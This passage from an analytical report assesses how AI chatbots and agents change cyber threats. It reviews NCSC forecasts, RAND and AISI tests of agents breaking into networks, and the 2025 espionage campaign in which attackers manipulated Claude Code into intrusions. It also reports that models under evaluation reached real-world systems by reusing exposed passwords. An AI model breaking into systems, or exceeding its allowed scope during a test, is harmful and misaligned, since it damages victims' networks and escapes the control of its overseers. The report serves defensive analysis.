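Explanations written with AI were as likely to contain a misunderstanding of the program as those written without it (ten of 48 in each case). But only people with AI described flaws that did not exist. The models' poor record at finding vulnerabilities is also out of date, given what GPT-6 Astra can do.

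The result about labels matters for training. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps people understand it because they have to decide what it does, a step they can skip if the AI supplies the name. One expert feared that novices would get through many programs "without actually understanding what's going on". The experiment did not test what novices could later do on their own, though in Tariq and colleagues' study, which used simpler tasks, some of the improvement lasted.

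### People without a security team

Most people and small firms have no security analyst to ask. A chatbot can explain a bank's security warning, tell a shop owner how to back up customer records, or suggest what to do after clicking on a suspicious link. Even simple advice can be useful. In November 2026, Martin reported the NCSC's view that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. But a chatbot's explanation of good practice helps only if someone then does the work, such as installing updates and closing old accounts.

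The public also uses chatbots to check for scams. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. This suggests that many people find it natural to ask a chatbot about a suspicious message. Unlike an email filter, a chatbot can explain its answer and take into account what the user tells it, for instance that they are not expecting a parcel.

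The ratio does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a message usually protects only themselves. OpenAI can also recognise a question such as "is this a scam?" more easily than a scammer's request to polish a business letter, so it probably undercounts the scammers. Three is also the upper end of the estimate.

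Counting questions doesn't measure the quality of the answers either. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a phishing detector, it missed about a fifth of ordinary scams. Newer models are probably better, but wrongly reassuring someone who has doubts could be worse than giving no answer if it persuades them to pay. The people in most danger may not ask. In the week-long romance-baiting experiment, nearly all the participants who became suspicious accepted the AI's excuses. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give people a mixture of real and fraudulent messages, let a random half consult a chatbot, and compare how often each half was deceived.

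### Who gains more?

Chatbots explain, translate and write for attackers as well as defenders, but defenders have the advantage of authorised access. They can show an assistant their source code, logs and network plans, and repair the flaws it finds, which protects everyone who installs the repair. NCC Group, a security consultancy, adds that defenders can more easily use the most capable models, because attackers must avoid exposing themselves. An intruder also usually needs several steps to reach anything valuable, and a mistake at any step may lead to detection.

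Attackers, however, can tolerate far more errors than defenders. An attacker may get into a network even if 99 of 100 phishing emails fail, while an analyst who wrongly dismisses one alert in a hundred may miss a serious attack. If AI doubles the number of attempts, a team that used to stop 99% of them must stop 99.5% to keep the number of successful attacks the same. Closing incidents 30% faster, as in Microsoft's study, would not necessarily achieve that.

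David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers will gain more than defenders, at least in the short term. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or fails, so an automated system can easily check the result, but defence often has no such signal. Defenders also work on systems in use, where a faulty update or a badly chosen firewall rule can stop a business as effectively as an attack, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

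Chismon's argument applies mainly to AI that acts by itself. An assistant that only explains an alert can do damage only if a person follows bad advice. He recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports, so his view is compatible with the benefits analysts have found. But defenders who use AI only for advice still act at human speed, which puts them at a greater disadvantage as attackers automate more of their work.

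In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies also expect attackers to benefit more in the near term, because AI shortens important stages of an attack and makes sophisticated flaws easier to exploit. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces work done with the NCSC, is more hopeful and describes how organisations can prepare now to "retain a defender advantage" by using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and eventually automate responses. The two views differ mainly over timing, since Chismon also thinks automated defence is worth building.

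Events so far give Chismon some support. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, though it said the attackers' tools were noisy and easy to detect. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI has clearly made attackers more efficient, but there is little evidence it has made their operations more effective. Chismon's view is most convincing for organisations that have neglected basic security, because faster attackers can now find weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

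## Which threats are new and which are amplified, now that assistants can also act?

Much of the attackers' speed that worries defenders comes from agents, which can search a network themselves rather than just tell an intruder how to do it, as a chatbot can. Security agencies have had to judge whether agents create new threats or amplify existing ones. The NCSC's judgements are the easiest to compare over time because it published assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026 and gave its probability terms fixed meanings.

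### Three assessments from one agency

The terms come from a scale used in British intelligence analysis, where each one stands for a set range of probabilities. The main ones, from least to most probable, are "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certain". A "realistic possibility" is less probable than something "likely", though the two can sound much the same in ordinary speech. The terms describe how probable an event is, not how large it will be, so a forecast that AI will "almost certainly" increase the number of attacks would come true if the number rose by 1%.

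In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and that the threat would come from better versions of existing methods. It rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers with five activities, on a scale from minimal to significant uplift. Only social engineering by novices got the top rating, with the qualifier "from low base". The NCSC expected novices to get moderate help with malware and other tools, and no help with moving through a network once they were inside.

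The NCSC's ratings do not quite match its text. It wrote that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable, yet it rated AI as more helpful in this area to novices than to organised criminals. This may be because a little help is a large improvement for someone who can do almost nothing. The assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

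By May 2025 the NCSC was paying more attention to software flaws. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* describes AI help with finding and exploiting them as highly likely to be the most significant development. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. But the agency thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

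The NCSC again expected attackers to use AI to improve existing methods instead of creating new ones. But it also expected AI systems to become new targets. Companies were connecting models to their data and industrial equipment, and the NCSC judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit this "additional threat vector", through prompt injection among other techniques.

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which extended its forecasts to 2028. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the agency now considers two developments highly likely by 2028: attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. A chapter of the review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), repeats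 the earlier view that attackers' goals are unlikely to change fundamentally, but that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

### Which forecasts held?

The forecast about phishing has held up best, and both the trials of AI-written emails and the accounts of former scam workers support it. The NCSC also predicted in 2024 that everyone, whatever they knew about security, would find it difficult to tell whether an email was genuine, but this is harder to confirm. Nine in ten of the German university staff who received a personalised AI email did not click on it, though some of them may never have read it.

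Phishing has not displaced other ways of breaking into systems. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways: phishing, flaws in public-facing software, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote access services. All four were available to attackers before ChatGPT.

The evidence on whether AI helps novices is mixed. In 2024, the NCSC judged that AI made it easier for novices to gather information and gain access to systems. Its assessment covered the two years to January 2026, when RAND finished its first trial. That trial was inconclusive, and the Cambridge study of criminal forums found little benefit for beginners. But AI helped novices most with the RAND trial's first questions, which are closest to the tasks the NCSC described.

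The NCSC expected AI to give attackers little help in moving through networks. This is consistent with Anthropic's data, in which only 54 of 832 banned accounts had used Claude this way. Guru and colleagues gave these 54 an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. They concluded that the most dangerous users were those who used AI in live operations.

The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely was the first to come into doubt. Within a few months, Anthropic found attackers who had handed most of an operation to an agent.

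### What an agent does with a request

Someone attacking with a chatbot has to read each suggestion, try it, and type in what happened. An agent's software does this work. It sends the user's goal to the model, runs the action the model proposes, adds the result to the model's input, and asks for the next action. This repeats until the model marks the goal as met or the software reaches a limit. The model's input therefore consists mostly of results from the computer, with few messages from the user.

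Users can still state the goal in plain language, so people who cannot program can use agents, as they could earlier conversational models. Their lack of skill matters less once the agent starts working, because it receives the whole error message, which novices in the university hacking contest often left out, and can try something else within seconds. One person can also run several agents at once, whereas a conversation takes up the user's attention.

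An agent's mistakes also take effect without anyone deciding to act on them. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The methods were old, but a chatbot that only gives advice cannot break into a system by accident. This is one of the clearer new threats, because the testers need not have intended to attack anyone outside the test.

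### RAND's re-test

In a study published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's first trial to Anthropic's agent Claude Code. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Claude Code, running the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus, solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it straightforward requests containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

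They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out complex attacks. Installation may still put off people without technical skills, but a chatbot can explain how to do it, and helping them get an agent running may be the most useful thing it does for unskilled attackers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent, because the models were newer too. RAND could have separated the two effects by giving people the 4.6 models in a chat window and running the 2025 models as agents. The university contest is better evidence about the interface, since people and agents there used the same models.

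Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They present this as a real-world danger, because an agent could continue where an earlier intruder left off if the victim had not fully repaired the damage. It also means that at least one run did not start from a clean system, so the reported times and costs may be slightly too low.

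The targets were also passive, with nobody watching the network, blocking suspicious connections or changing passwords during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that researchers now need tests with active defenders, which are much more expensive and give results that depend on the defenders' skill. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unrepaired systems "very soon, if not now". This goes beyond what the test showed, but it is plausible for published flaws, which an attacker does not have to discover.

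### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known real case, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyber attacks themselves".

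Guru and colleagues later described how the attackers and the agent divided the work. The attackers set the strategy, while the agent explored the networks, chose what to examine next and adapted when it came across unexpected systems. The agent also collected and compressed the data, but people directed the final step of moving it out of the networks. The NCSC's forecast that skilled people would still be needed was therefore correct, though they had less to do than the forecast might suggest.

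How little the human operators did is in dispute. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics were sceptical of Anthropic's account. A percentage like this depends heavily on what one counts. An agent takes many small steps, so it can perform most of the actions in an operation while people make the few decisions that matter most. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by an AI policy think tank, calls the system "semi-autonomous", which seems a fairer description.

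The evidence also comes only from Anthropic, which sells the agent. The company did not publish the traces that security firms usually share after an attack, such as the attackers' internet addresses, so outsiders could not easily compare its account with their own records. There is no particular reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, but only Anthropic has seen the logs behind its judgement of how much the AI contributed.

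Even if the attack happened exactly as described, it may not have been new. Guru and colleagues found that the group used 30 techniques from MITRE's public catalogue. The median account in their study used 16, and several accounts they rated as low-risk used more than 30. All 13,873 malicious actions they recorded across the accounts fitted existing categories in the catalogue. They still consider the campaign novel because an agent linked the stages and made decisions along the way, and the catalogue has no category for that.

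They also found that attackers in general were moving in this direction. The share of accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score also gives extra points for using agentic tools, so a shift to Claude Code during the year would have raised scores even if nobody had attempted anything worse. Changes in the techniques attackers used are more direct evidence, though they are fairly small. The use of AI to list accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

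### The autumn of 2026

When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne reasoned that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" but could find and exploit old weaknesses at a once unimaginable scale. Software makers were already fixing far more flaws, with over 1,000 fixes to the core of Linux in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

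Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that attackers had used agent software designed for authorised security testing in incidents at organisations in several sectors. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

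The November statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level if attackers switch from older methods to agents. Reported totals may also lag because victims take time to notice and report a breach. However, "marked rise" gives no figure, and the reports probably give a better picture of agents than of other uses of AI, because these agents are noisy and investigators can recognise them more easily than a careful person who asks a chatbot for advice. The NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter if their developers prioritise stealth.

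The agency wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were "new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. In the same post, it described "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. These statements are consistent if the first is about the individual steps and the second is about the whole operation. For example, a person could always have searched all of a company's servers for a forgotten password, but few would have had the patience.

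NCSC's tone changed a week later, on 1 December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prompted the publication. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then reported that a newer version of the model had completed that range in six of ten attempts.

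For its next major test AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which models a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

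| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and that estimate applies only to this network.

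This test separates the model's effect from the interface's better than RAND's does. All three models worked as agents on the same network, so the difference between total failure and total success came mainly from the models, which OpenAI released within about four months of each other. Being able to act through agent software was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt.

The test had no defenders either, and AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

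But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. That phrase covers more than one level of the probability scale, and it appeared in a blog post, not a formal assessment. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the tone of the May 2025 forecast. A model had now carried out a complete break-in of a fairly well-protected simulated network without human help.

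### More of the same, or fast enough to be new?

The statements of 24 November and 1 December seem to conflict because they describe different systems. The first is about attackers who mostly had cheap open-weight models or access through illegal resellers, while the second is about the best closed models in a laboratory. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, that could happen as early as January to March.

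That estimate may be too short. AISI's earlier analysis of the gap was based on progress up to February 2026, and AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match more recent jumps in ability.

Horne calls all this amplification because the weaknesses and their remedies are old. An organisation that repairs its software, removes forgotten accounts and watches its network is protected against both people and agents. There is little practical reason to call a threat new if it needs no new defence. Martin reports the annual review's judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can change them, provided that they invest in doing so.

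The opposing argument concerns time and cost. At the median price of $168, breaking into 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost $16,800 in model usage, and the attempts could run at the same time. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches on internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)" and says that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. A company that takes three days to patch may have been reasonably safe last year but may not be now, even if its systems have not changed. IAPS points out that hospitals and schools, which are frequent targets and lack resources, may struggle to keep up.

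It seems better to call agent-run attacks amplified rather than new if a skilled team could have carried out the same steps. Some of these attacks, such as a thorough search of thousands of small organisations for one forgotten key, were possible before but not worth the labour. If "not feasible before" included such attacks, almost any large saving in labour would create a new threat, and the term "new" would be much less useful. Prompt injection is different because the weakness lies in the language model itself. Accidental break-ins by agents are also different because they happen without an attacker.

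| Threat | New or amplified | Who says so | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages | Amplified | NCSC, January 2024 | Personalised AI emails drew more clicks than generic ones in trials; no reliable measure of extra losses |
| Long online frauds | Amplified | Gressel and colleagues | Scam workers' accounts of using ChatGPT daily; a week-long experiment with 22 people |
| Malware writing | Amplified | OpenAI, October 2025 | Banned accounts whose users gained no ability beyond public sources |
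| Leaks of what users type | Amplified | David C and Paul J of the NCSC, 2023 | Several leaks since, some of very personal conversations |
| Discovery of unknown flaws | Amplified | NCSC, May 2025 | Record numbers of repairs; one criminal exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop |
| Attacks on known weaknesses | Amplified | NCSC, 24 November 2026 | Incidents in several sectors since September, without a published count |
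| Complex attacks by unskilled people | Amplified | Sperisen and colleagues | Claude Code solved every RAND challenge, against undefended targets |
| Break-ins to well-protected networks without human help | Amplified, so far only in tests | AISI | 23 successes in 23 completed runs by two models, with no defenders |
| Agents that link the stages of an attack | New to Guru and colleagues; amplified on Horne's argument | Guru and colleagues; Horne, in Martin | One campaign against about 30 organisations, known mainly from Anthropic's account |
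| Prompt injection | New | NCSC, May 2025 | Researchers' demonstrations in products on sale, including EchoLeak |
| Accidental break-ins by agents | New, because no attacker is needed | Cases reported by Martin | Models from four companies reached real systems during evaluations in summer 2026 |
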